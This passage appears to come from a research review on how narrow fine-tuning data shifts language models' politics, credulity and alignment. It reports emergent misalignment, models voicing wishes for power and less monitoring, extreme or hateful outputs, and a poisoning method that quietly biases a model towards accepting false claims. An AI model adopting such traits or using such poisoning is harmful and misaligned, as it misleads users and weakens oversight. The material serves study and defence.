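The business datasets came close to these results with less than a third as many examples. The right-leaning business model shifted by −0.135, or 73% of the right-leaning economics model's shift. The left-leaning business model shifted by +0.131, or 78% of the left-leaning economics model's shift, and fifty answers about personnel policy produced a shift of +0.152, or 90% of it. A hundred short answers from a country music fan moved the model by about −0.22 on the ten topics, slightly further than 200 answers about economics did.

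The balanced economics model moved to the right by 0.05. If it is used as the control, the right-leaning answers account for a shift of about −0.15 and the left-leaning ones for +0.25. On the Political Compass Test, where −10 is the far economic left, the balanced model moved from −8.38 to −3.50. The right-leaning model scored −4.00, so its slant added no rightward shift beyond the effect of balanced economics on that test.

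The dry academic voice of the balanced answers is a better candidate explanation for Graham and colleagues' results than their own, that economics itself has right-coded implications. They also had a Claude model rewrite the answers in the conversational tone of a chat assistant and told it to preserve every argument. After training on the rewritten answers, GPT-4.1 moved by only 0.02. On OpinionQA, the collection of Pew survey questions behind IdeoINST, its lean towards Democrats barely changed (from 0.047 to 0.046), whereas the academic version reduced it to 0.034. If the economics itself were responsible, the two versions should have had much the same effect.

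### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also tried to provoke the models with 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views and 85 about extreme left-wing ones. A judge model scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. Another 40 prompts came from imaginary users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as stopping insulin for a spiritual reason. The judge scored the answers to these for pushback, from 0 for endorsing the plan to 1 for firmly correcting it.

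| Model | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts | Pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Business, right-leaning | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Country fan | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Personnel policy | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
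| Accurate wellness writer | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Supplement salesperson | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Pseudoscientific wellness writer | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Right-leaning models gave hereditary explanations of racial inequality, took antisemitic forgeries seriously and disparaged transgender people. Left-leaning models defended political violence and described liberal democracy as a front for class rule. Some of these answers came from prompts that asked for the best case for revolution or for a persuasive essay, so they don't necessarily show that the model had adopted the position it argued. But the right-leaning economics model gave one of its answers about race when asked simply what it thought of Black people.

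The judge scored how well a model resisted extreme views, and the researchers subtracted that score from 1 to get its extremity score. The judge's instructions give a deflection or an unexplained refusal 0.4 to 0.6 for resistance, which becomes the same range for extremity. A model that merely stopped explaining its refusals could therefore average 0.5 without writing anything hateful. This could matter for the country fan model, which was trained on answers of one or two sentences, although some of its published answers are plainly antisemitic.

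The right-leaning economics model also became more extreme on the left-wing prompts, and the balanced model tied with it on the right-wing ones. In a rerun with more answers per prompt, the right-leaning model scored higher (0.40) than the balanced one (0.29), but the balanced model was still well above the base model (0.14). Part of the rise therefore looks like a general loss of resistance to provocative prompts rather than the spread of an ideology.

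### The same advice in a different tone

The study tests tone mainly with food-safety data. One version has a risk scientist explain how to handle food, while another has a wellness writer give advice in the style of a glossy magazine, with talk of wholesomeness and purity. Graham and colleagues measured the effect on a scale from rigorously scientific (0) to credulous (1). Training on the wellness version raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.48 on health, 0.53 on architecture and 0.41 on pet care, although every fact in the data was defensible.

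These numbers overstate the change in the model's beliefs. The judge is instructed to ignore whether an answer is correct and to score its style, counting warm, aspirational language as a sign of credulity. A model that had learned only to sound like a wellness magazine would therefore score higher. The model's score rose by 0.27 even on the control questions about hobbies, which supports this suspicion.

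The fall in pushback from 0.74 to 0.58 is more convincing, because that score depends on whether the model corrected the user. When a user blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the base model corrected them, while the wellness model sympathised and supported their wish to take action. A warm tone can make it difficult for a model to correct a user, even if it has learned no false facts.

Still, the two versions differ in content as well as tone. In the published sample about bacteria, the scientist explains growth rates, acidity and why some organisms multiply in a refrigerator, whereas the wellness writer recommends a thermometer and describes a personal routine. Training on the wellness answer also gives the model less practice in citing evidence. A model can also push back less without being trained on a wellness voice. The right-leaning business model scored even lower, at 0.51, after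 training on 62 answers about corporate finance.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated tone better. They took real chatbot conversations, had a model rewrite each answer more warmly while trying to keep its content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.43 percentage points higher, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The researchers also rewrote the same answers in a cold, concise style and fine-tuned three of the models on those. Error rates for these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so rewriting and fine-tuning alone cannot explain the warm models' errors.

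A conversational assistant tone weakened the political shifts, at least in open answers. Claude rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in this tone too, with the arguments unchanged, and GPT-4.1's shift fell from −0.20 to −0.13. The left-leaning shift fell from +0.20 to +0.16. But when the right-leaning models had to choose between fixed options, the conversational version was the more right-wing of the two:

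| Test | Base model | Right-leaning, academic | Right-leaning, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers, shift | – | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Forced choices, share of left-coded options | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Political Compass, economic axis | −8.38 | −4.00 | +1.38 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, closest German party | Greens | Greens | FDP |

(The Wahl-O-Mat is a German government questionnaire that matches voters to parties, and the FDP is a pro-market party.)

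One possible reason is that the academic voice, with its talk of incentives and efficiency, makes open answers sound right-leaning, whereas a choice between two letters has no wording to create that impression. The academic model was also less consistent on the forced choices. Its majority answer changed on 40% of the questions when the researchers reversed the order of the options, compared with 23% for the conversational model, and this inconsistency pulled its score towards the middle. A developer who noticed only that the conversational model sounded milder would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its politics.

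### Fine-tuning, five examples or a persona prompt

On new economics questions, five examples worked almost as well as fine-tuning. They moved the base model by −0.21 for the right-leaning data, against −0.26 after training, and by +0.17 for the left-leaning data, against +0.24. The results on other topics were much less even:

| Untrained topic | Right: fine-tuned | Right: five examples | Left: fine-tuned | Left: five examples |
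|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Average of ten topics | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting can preview the direction of fine-tuning's effect with little compute, but their results support this only for the left-leaning data. Five left-leaning examples produced about three quarters of the full shift from fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples barely moved the model on average, so a developer who relied on them would have missed most of the rightward shift. On criminal justice, where training moved the model furthest right, the examples moved it left.

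The comparison also confounds the method with the amount of data. The fine-tuned model trained on 200 answers in four passes, while the prompted model saw only five answers. The researchers could have given the base model all 200 in one prompt, since they total roughly 30,000 words, which fits within GPT-4.1's limit. Amplification therefore includes any effect the other 195 answers would have had in the prompt.

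Graham and colleagues also tried simply telling GPT-4.1 to be an economist who emphasises market efficiency. The model adopted the dry prose at once, but its views on other subjects changed less, and less coherently, than with the five examples. The researchers describe this result qualitatively. It is plausible because the persona description names a method of analysis, while the example answers contain dozens of specific judgements about taxes and regulation.

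A persona prompt can also have a stronger effect than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on another group's data, which trains it to claim that it is conscious, produced attitudes such as a wish for more autonomy or a dislike of monitoring in 31.5% of cases on average. The average was 27.4% with ten examples in the prompt instead, and 82.3% with an instruction to pretend to be conscious. Fine-tuning and the ten examples had similar averages but differed widely on some attitudes. For example, the model expressed a wish for more power in 51% of cases after fine-tuning and 87% with the ten examples.

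For tone, prompting had a weaker effect than fine-tuning. An earlier version of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), compares two models fine-tuned for warmth with the original models given the warmth instructions in a prompt. The prompt also raised error rates, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, but less consistently than training did.

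### Does the model infer an author?

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers an identity from the data. Someone who defends low taxes on capital in academic prose probably also has views on crime and the environment, and GPT-4.1 was trained on a lot of text by such people. Fine-tuning could raise the probability of 200 answers separately, or it could make the model write more like someone who would give all of them. The second change would also affect its answers about prisons.

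The idea comes largely from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect mostly disappeared when the requests in the training data presented the same code as teaching material. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from training on incorrect advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to earn money.

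Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They searched for features that had become more active after training, and found one that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on about 200 harmless examples also restored normal behaviour.

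Persona vectors are a simpler way to find such a direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. A researcher records the model's internal activity $h$ while it writes answers that show a trait and again while it writes answers that don't, then takes the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

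Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if negative. Researchers can use the same vector to check whether fine-tuning has moved a model towards the trait. Graham and colleagues leave this test of their own models to later work, so the evidence that an identity mediates the political shifts is behavioural.

Some of that evidence is suggestive. The right-leaning economics model accepted claims about race when a prompt presented them academically but resisted conspiracy theories, which fits a professor better than a generic partisan. The classical connoisseur model moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and left on the environment (+0.08), roughly as one might expect of a snobbish music professor.

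The best causal evidence concerns misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the broad change depends on a representation of the speaker. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. The differences in internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent who is speaking. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the speaker directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), discussed below, offers a counterexample.

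This shows that the representation existed before the fine-tuning and can cause the behaviour. The 0.0% is less impressive than it looks, though, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left it nothing to generalise. Nadaf also tested only one model.

Weckauff and colleagues report a counterexample to the idea that fine-tuning installs one consistent character. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, but others produced harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems. If each model had acquired a consistent character, its self-description should have matched its conduct.

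Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found more direct evidence that political effects do not follow regional stereotypes. Terry trained one copy of the same Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. Under those stereotypes, the first copy should have become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed their answers to nine political questions, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. Both supported gun rights and abortion more strongly than the base model. When Terry asked them to explain their answers, the replies were often incoherent.

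Terry's data may contain too little about the author. Every example pairs the same question with only a team name as the answer, whereas the country fan explains what makes a song good. The training also taught the models to state preferences, which the base model usually declined to do. A cautious conclusion is that a cultural association alone does not guarantee a political shift and that the reasons given in the answers may matter.

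Simple word associations also play some part. Graham and colleagues asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The right-leaning academic model chose right-coded directions 54% of the time and the left-leaning one 42%, compared with 47% for the base model. Theories of an author's identity don't predict that a free-market economist will prefer right to left. Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between words, partly because the choice between east and west did not change.

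The general political neurons that Zhang and colleagues found offer a third explanation. If answers about taxes and crime depend on the same neurons, training on one topic will change answers about the other, whether or not the model represents an author. This is compatible with the persona account, since those neurons could be part of how a model represents a political type of person. Researchers could help determine how much each explanation contributes by copying a persona vector from the economics models into the base model and checking whether the base model's views on crime and the environment move together.

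### Other tests, human writers and a smaller model

The main shifts also appear when other models replace GPT-4.1 as the judge. Results from three other judge models matched closely on which topics moved and in which direction, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but the size of the shifts varied. The two economics models scored −0.14 and +0.24 with GPT-4o as the judge, and −0.21 and +0.15 with Claude Sonnet 5. The near-perfect symmetry between left and right in the original results therefore comes partly from the use of GPT-4.1 as the judge.

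In a forced-choice test, which needed no judge, GPT-4.1 models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to each of 159 questions. The base model chose the left-coded answer 70% of the time, the right-leaning economics model 42%, the balanced one 59% and the left-leaning one 86%. The researchers at first always listed the right-coded answer first. This inflated the measured rightward shift, because the right-leaning model tended to pick the first option. Presenting both orders reduced it from 38 to 27 percentage points.

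Another worry is that Claude wrote nearly all the training data, so Graham and colleagues collected questions and answers written without any model from the websites of American think tanks, 147 from the right and 92 from the left. The right-wing set moved GPT-4.1 by −0.07 and the left-wing set by +0.11. On the prompts about extreme views, the share of highly extreme answers rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after the right-wing set and to 5.1% after the left-wing one. The think-tank text is openly political, so these results show that human text can have the effect but are little evidence about innocuous data.

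The question-and-answer format may matter here. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but synthetic instructions and answers based on the same content did. The think-tank texts were human-written but already in question-and-answer form.

The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma-3 12B. The right-leaning economics data moved its open answers by −0.04 and the left-leaning data by +0.09. The balanced data moved them by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data did, so the right-wing slant had no rightward effect relative to that control. The forced choices followed the expected order. The right-leaning model chose left-coded options 21% of the time, the balanced one 32% and the left-leaning one 46%, compared with 39% for the base model.

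Gemma may simply have learned less from the data. Its shifts grew when the researchers trained it for longer or gave the low-rank adapter a higher rank. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a relationship that would explain this. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on that subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) and on another ($p_{\text{out}}$). Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed

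$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of subjects. A model that has learned the trained behaviour weakly should therefore also show it weakly elsewhere. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model that they had left out of the calculation, the fit was good for sycophancy (a median $R^2$ of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and looser for unsafe advice (0.67).

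### Mixing in generic data

Developers rarely fine-tune on one narrow topic alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that such training leaves strong traces in a model, which remain detectable even against the much larger changes that turn a raw language model into a chat model. The paper recommends mixing in ordinary data. Graham and colleagues tested this by adding 200 everyday and programming questions, answered by GPT-4.1 itself, to the 200 economics examples.

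The mixture nearly eliminated the rightward shift, which shrank from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant on only two of the ten topics, the environment and science. The leftward shift shrank only by half, to +0.10, and remained significant on all ten. The right-leaning model's extremity on the right-wing prompts dropped from 0.40 to 0.22, still above the base model's 0.14.

Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean, saying that data that work against the lean lose more of their effect when diluted. The generic data may also contribute, because the base model wrote the answers, and training on them teaches the new model to keep behaving like the base model. Economics also made up only about 40% of the training text, because the 1:1 ratio counts examples and the generic answers were longer. Chen and colleagues' slanted examples still had an effect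 under much heavier dilution, but there were 1,000 of them and they were openly political.

Another option is to train only some of the model's layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a model could learn unsafe medical advice when they updated only its last three layers, and that less of it spread to other subjects than when they updated the first three. But the choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. Training only the last layers might not help with politics either, since Zhang and colleagues found most of their political neurons in those layers, which this method would still train.

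## Rewording claims and weakening the correction of errors

Unlike Graham and colleagues, whose economics answers had a political slant, De Lima and colleagues tried to bias a model without slanted answers. Each of their training examples pairs a factual claim with its correct verdict, and they changed only how strongly training corrected certain mistakes. They wanted the model to accept false claims a little too readily when the claims came in a particular style, such as with the backing of an unnamed expert, and otherwise behave as before.

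Researchers who study how search engines and social media affect judgement cannot easily expose volunteers to misinformation for months, so De Lima and colleagues used models to simulate readers who are susceptible to one style of persuasion. They call these models personas, although no prompt assigns them an identity.

### A million reworded claims

Their dataset, FrameRef, starts from FEVER and FEVEROUS, two collections of claims that human annotators checked against Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and unverifiable claims, the researchers had 191,817, each with the label "SUPPORTS" or "REFUTES" according to the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then restated every claim in five framings:

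| Framing | What the rewording should add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." |
| Authoritative | an unnamed expert or respected institution | "According to a widely recognized authority on historical figures, …" |
| Consensus | broad agreement | "It is widely acknowledged that …" |
| Emotional | emotional language | "Texas is the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist …" |
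| Sensationalist | sensational language | "Blasting onto the music scene, blues legend …" |
| Prestige | high status or elite institutions | "A renowned blues guitarist, …" |

De Lima and colleagues left out moral and political framings because these usually add implications that were not in the original claim.

A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, checked whether each rewording still answered the same yes-or-no question as the original. It rejected 77,162 of the 959,085 rewordings (8%), including 19% of those with the consensus framing and 3% of those with the authoritative one. De Lima and colleagues have published the remaining rewordings and the originals, 1,073,740 claims in total, for others to reuse.

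The check seems to have been rather loose. The emotional version of the Vaughan claim omits the word "Dallas". If Vaughan had been born in Houston, the original would be false and the emotional version true, yet both would have the label "REFUTES". This example passed the check, and the researchers chose it to illustrate the dataset. Some labels in FrameRef are therefore probably wrong, even though nobody falsified them.

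A different difficulty with the authoritative and consensus framings is that they add information to the claim. Classic framing experiments present the same facts in logically equivalent forms, so a change in people's judgement is hard to justify. But a reader who is told that "an expert says that Vaughan was born in Dallas" can reasonably become more confident in the claim, even though the expert is invented.

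De Lima and colleagues also tested the rewordings on 120 people, using all six versions of 40 claims, half of them true. Ten people judged each version of each claim without looking anything up, which gave 2,400 judgements. Participants accepted 70.4% of the true claims and 45.0% of the false ones. The difference between these acceptance rates was 52.8 percentage points on topics they knew well and 10.3 on topics they did not. The researchers report that the framings measurably affected accuracy and confidence. However, each framing received only about 200 judgements on false claims, so chance can move its acceptance rate by about seven points either way. Participants also judged whether a claim was accurate, not whether two versions made the same claim, so this test does not make up for the loose check.

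### Correcting some mistakes less

De Lima and colleagues wanted a model that still judged each claim but erred somewhat more often towards accepting those attributed to experts. The most obvious method, relabelling false claims in the authoritative framing as "SUPPORTS", failed. Every authoritative claim then had the same label, so the model could get them all right by recognising the style and ignoring the content.

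They therefore kept the correct labels and multiplied the loss on false claims in the target framing by a factor α between 0 and 1. They call this loss attenuation. If $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its correct verdict, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where the weight $w_i$ is α for false claims in the target framing and 1 for everything else.

Suppose the target is the authoritative framing and α is 0.3. The model reads a false claim attributed to an expert and gives "REFUTES" a probability of only 0.4. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, but attenuation multiplies it by α, which reduces it to 0.27 and shrinks the correction to the model's weights in the same proportion. The loss stays at 0.92 if the model makes the same mistake on the claim in its original wording, or if it gives "SUPPORTS" a probability of 0.4 for a true claim attributed to an expert.

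An extreme case shows why this creates a bias. Imagine a model that cannot tell true claims from false ones and sees equal numbers of both in the target framing. If it gives "SUPPORTS" the same probability $p$ every time, its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln p + \alpha \ln(1-p)\right],$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. With α = 1 the best choice is 0.5, and with α = 0.3 it is 0.77. The model learns to lean towards acceptance because wrongly accepting a claim costs it less than wrongly doubting one.

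Multiplying the loss by 0.3 also has the same average effect on the total loss as randomly leaving out 70% of those examples. Attackers usually cannot change the training loss in a commercial fine-tuning service, but they might therefore get a similar result by curating the data so that claims attributed to experts are nearly always true. Fact-checking every line of such a dataset would reveal no errors.

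### What stayed stable

The main measure is the mean probability that a model gives to "SUPPORTS" on refuted claims. If $R$ is the set of false claims in the test,

$$\text{MSPR} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} P(\text{SUPPORTS} \mid x).$$

A higher value means the model is more credulous. The researchers also measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims the model accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

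A stability regime is a range of training settings in which attenuation shifts the MSPR in the target framing while balanced accuracy stays close to that of a control fine-tune with α = 1. De Lima and colleagues used 15,000 examples because, with ordinary fine-tuning, the MSPR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct jumped to 0.642 between 15,000 and 25,000. They then trained three models for each framing with α = 0.3. Overall balanced accuracy stayed within 0.015 of the control's, and the MSPR in the target framing rose by up to 0.053. The researchers count these results as stable.

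This stability is less impressive because accuracy was low to begin with. The control's balanced accuracy was 0.536 and the attenuated models scored between 0.529 and 0.551, all only slightly better than guessing. The human participants' acceptance rates correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.63. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B on a balanced sample of FEVEROUS claims without evidence, and 0.76 with it. Its prompts and claims were different, but the comparison suggests that the FrameRef models were not using all the information stored in Llama.

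Fine-tuning on correct verdicts did not help either, since Llama already scored 0.554 before any training. This is understandable because the prompt contains no evidence, and the researchers kept claims based on the same Wikipedia page from appearing in both the training and test sets. Learning that a claim about a guitarist is false does not help a model judge a claim about a river. The training could, however, easily change how likely the model is to say yes in general. Because accuracy is low to begin with and has little room to fall, a model can also become more credulous without failing the stability test.

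### Is the bias tied to the framing?

De Lima and colleagues describe the shifts as localised, with partial spillover to other framings. If so, a model trained to be credulous about one framing should have changed most when tested on that framing. Their published averages for Llama give these shifts in MSPR from the control:

| Target framing in training | Shift in the target framing | Average shift in the other five wordings |
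|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | +0.053 | +0.052 |
| Sensationalist | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| Prestige | +0.024 | +0.025 |
| Consensus | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Emotional | −0.019 | −0.025 |

The authoritative model's MSPR rose almost as much on claims attributed to an authority (from 0.569 to 0.622) as on claims in their original wording (from 0.529 to 0.585). Across all six wordings, it rose by between 0.047 and 0.056. The training made this model slightly more credulous in general, so "spillover" is too weak a word for the effect.

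The framings differed in how much the whole model moved, but chance differences between training runs could account for much of this. De Lima and colleagues found that results varied more between runs as α fell, and each figure is an average of only three models. They conclude that attenuation does not reliably make Llama more credulous when the target framing is emotional. That may be true, but a general drop of about 0.02 might also disappear with three new runs. Attenuation probably has some effect of its own, since the MSPR rose steadily as they lowered α in the authoritative runs.

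De Lima and colleagues also trained a control that applied the reduced weight to a matched number of false claims chosen at random from all framings. Its overall MSPR rose by 0.109, about twice as much as the authoritative model's. They take this as evidence that random attenuation weakens rejection globally while targeted attenuation has a local effect. But the random control's shifts varied more across framings than the authoritative model's, from +0.013 on emotional claims to +0.208 on prestige claims. The control shows that the choice of examples can affect the size of the shift, but it gives no evidence that the shift stays within a framing.

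The wording of the test claims seems to have mattered more than any of this training. Even the control's MSPR ranged from 0.431 on sensationalist claims to 0.618 on consensus claims. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 other models in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* and likewise found that the source a user cites for an answer was among the most influential framings.

### The reversed effect in Mistral

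When De Lima and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct in the same way, lowering α reduced the MSPR instead of raising it. At α = 0.3, the overall MSPR fell from 0.682 to 0.588 for the emotional model and by smaller amounts for the consensus, prestige and sensationalist models. It barely changed for the authoritative model (0.685). The researchers decided that Mistral was unsuitable for their simulation.

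These models probably did not become more sceptical. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, Mistral still accepted 75.5% of false claims, yet its MSPR was 0.046. If "SUPPORTS" and "REFUTES" held all the probability, every accepted claim would score at least 0.5, and the average would be at least about 0.38. Most of the probability must have gone to other text, perhaps the same words with different spacing or capital letters. De Lima and colleagues interpret the low MSPR as a strong shift against accepting false claims, but the model's verdicts contradict this.

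A milder version of the problem may explain part of the reversed effect. The emotional model's average confidence in its chosen verdict was about 0.11 lower than the control's, whether the verdict was right or wrong, and its MSPR fell by about as much. Comparing how many false claims each model accepted would better test whether attenuation made Mistral more or less credulous.

### A feed that responds to acceptance

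A shift of 0.05 is small for a single claim, but De Lima and colleagues tested whether such shifts would add up if a recommendation system kept showing the model claims similar to those it had accepted. In their simulation, a model judges 100 claims in a row. When it accepts a claim, the simulation draws the next one from the five unseen claims most similar to the last few it encountered, with closer matches more likely. After a rejection, the next claim is random. Their original design also limits the next draw to false claims after the model accepts a false one, because easily verified true claims had otherwise dominated the runs.

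The linear score adds the probability of the model's verdict when it is right and subtracts it when it is wrong. A model that is right with a probability of 0.9 and then wrong with 0.6 has a score of 0.3. A second score adds the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the correct verdicts, so confident mistakes lower it sharply and values closer to zero are better. For each framing, the researchers ran three models 100 times each. They repeated the experiment without feedback, drawing every claim at random, and left out the emotional models because attenuation had not made them more credulous.

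| Model | Overall rise in MSPR | Linear score, feedback | Linear score, no feedback | Log score, feedback | Log score, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 7.38 | 16.04 | −128.8 | −110.6 |
| Consensus | 0.016 | 5.56 | 16.05 | −136.7 | −115.0 |
| Prestige | 0.026 | 5.11 | 17.25 | −137.6 | −111.6 |
| Sensationalist | 0.034 | 3.86 | 17.97 | −144.6 | −114.5 |
| Authoritative | 0.053 | 2.69 | 17.47 | −147.9 | −115.1 |

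With feedback, every attenuated model did worse than the control. Without feedback, the linear scores were the same or slightly better, and the logarithmic scores only a little worse. De Lima and colleagues attribute this to a biased model accepting more claims in certain framings and then receiving more claims like them.

If that were the main cause, each model should have encountered more claims in its own target framing than the control did. Only the sensationalist model did, and the difference was small (1,640 against 1,610 out of 10,000 encounters). The authoritative model encountered about 1,770 authoritative claims, against 1,780 for the control. The consensus model encountered slightly fewer consensus claims than the control, and the prestige model encountered the same number of prestige claims.

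A general increase in credulity can explain the results even if framing has no effect. Suppose a control accepts 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and a more credulous model accepts 65% and 55%. On an equal mix, each is right 55% of the time, because the credulous model's gain on true claims offsets its loss on false ones. But if false claims make up 80% of the feed, the control is right 52% of the time and the credulous model 49%. The rule that limits the next draw to false claims would raise their share of the feed in this way, and it would apply most often to the models that accept the most false claims.

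The table fits this account, since the more a model's overall MSPR had risen, the worse it did with feedback on both scores. But the table covers only four models, and not all the differences are clear. The 95% intervals for the linear scores of the consensus and prestige models overlap with the control's, and these intervals come from 300 runs of just three trained models. Still, the simulation shows how a test on random claims can miss a bias that becomes harmful when a model's answers determine what it reads next.

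### When the wording changes the claim

FrameRef's rewordings are meant to leave the claim intact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied a case in which a small change of wording made a true statement false. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported that 183 people had faced legal action, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on passages that combined either number with either wording, then asked the models about the fires.

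In 7 of 12 answers, models trained on passages with the arrest wording and the correct number, 24, claimed that there had been arson arrests. With the inflated number, 183, they did so in 8 of 12. Models trained on the charge wording never made this claim, even with the inflated number. The false claim therefore came from the wording, with or without the inflated number. The samples are tiny, but the contrast appeared in all three training runs. A verification model that accepts a change from "Dallas" to "Texas" might well accept a change from "charged" to "arrested".

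Tian and Rizoiu also give a reason not to rely on a model's direct verdicts, which are all that the MSPR measures. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital to the true one at least 95.8% of the time. But when a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cards based on their answers to seven yes-or-no questions, it picked the false one only 2.7 to 21.3% of the time. In a follow-up, they corrected one model with true statements until it again preferred the right capitals in at least 96.4% of comparisons. Its answers then led to the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% for a model that received the same correction but never learned the falsehoods. The damage was much smaller when the original training included the true statements alongside the false ones.

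Citing authorities seems to matter little when the training text itself argues for a falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Revising the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference to how firmly the model held the false belief. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the false fact directly.

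Slocum and colleagues placed a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened beliefs that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised the documents as false, so a failure to understand the notice does not explain why the beliefs persisted.

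## Changing the instruction attached to the training examples

Other researchers have had more success than Slocum and colleagues had with their notice. They put before the training answer an instruction to which that answer is a reasonable response.

In the best-known example, a control dataset by Betley and colleagues, users requested the insecure code for teaching purposes, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Supplying a security flaw for a class on security doesn't suggest the bad intentions that slipping one into a stranger's program does.

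Tan et al. and Wichers et al. independently developed a general method of this kind, and both published it in October 2025 under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Both train the model with an instruction that requests the unwanted trait, then test it without that instruction.

### Asking for Spanish to get English

The simplest experiment by Tan and colleagues uses short arithmetic problems in English. They had GPT-4o rewrite every worked solution in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these solutions learned both traits and also showed them when answering unrelated questions.

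They then tried to teach GPT-4.1 to write in capitals but not in Spanish. They kept the answers unchanged, put the inoculation prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, and trained as before. At test time they removed the prompt and asked 100 everyday questions. The model almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals, although no training example contained capitalised English. When the inoculation prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and rarely used capitals.

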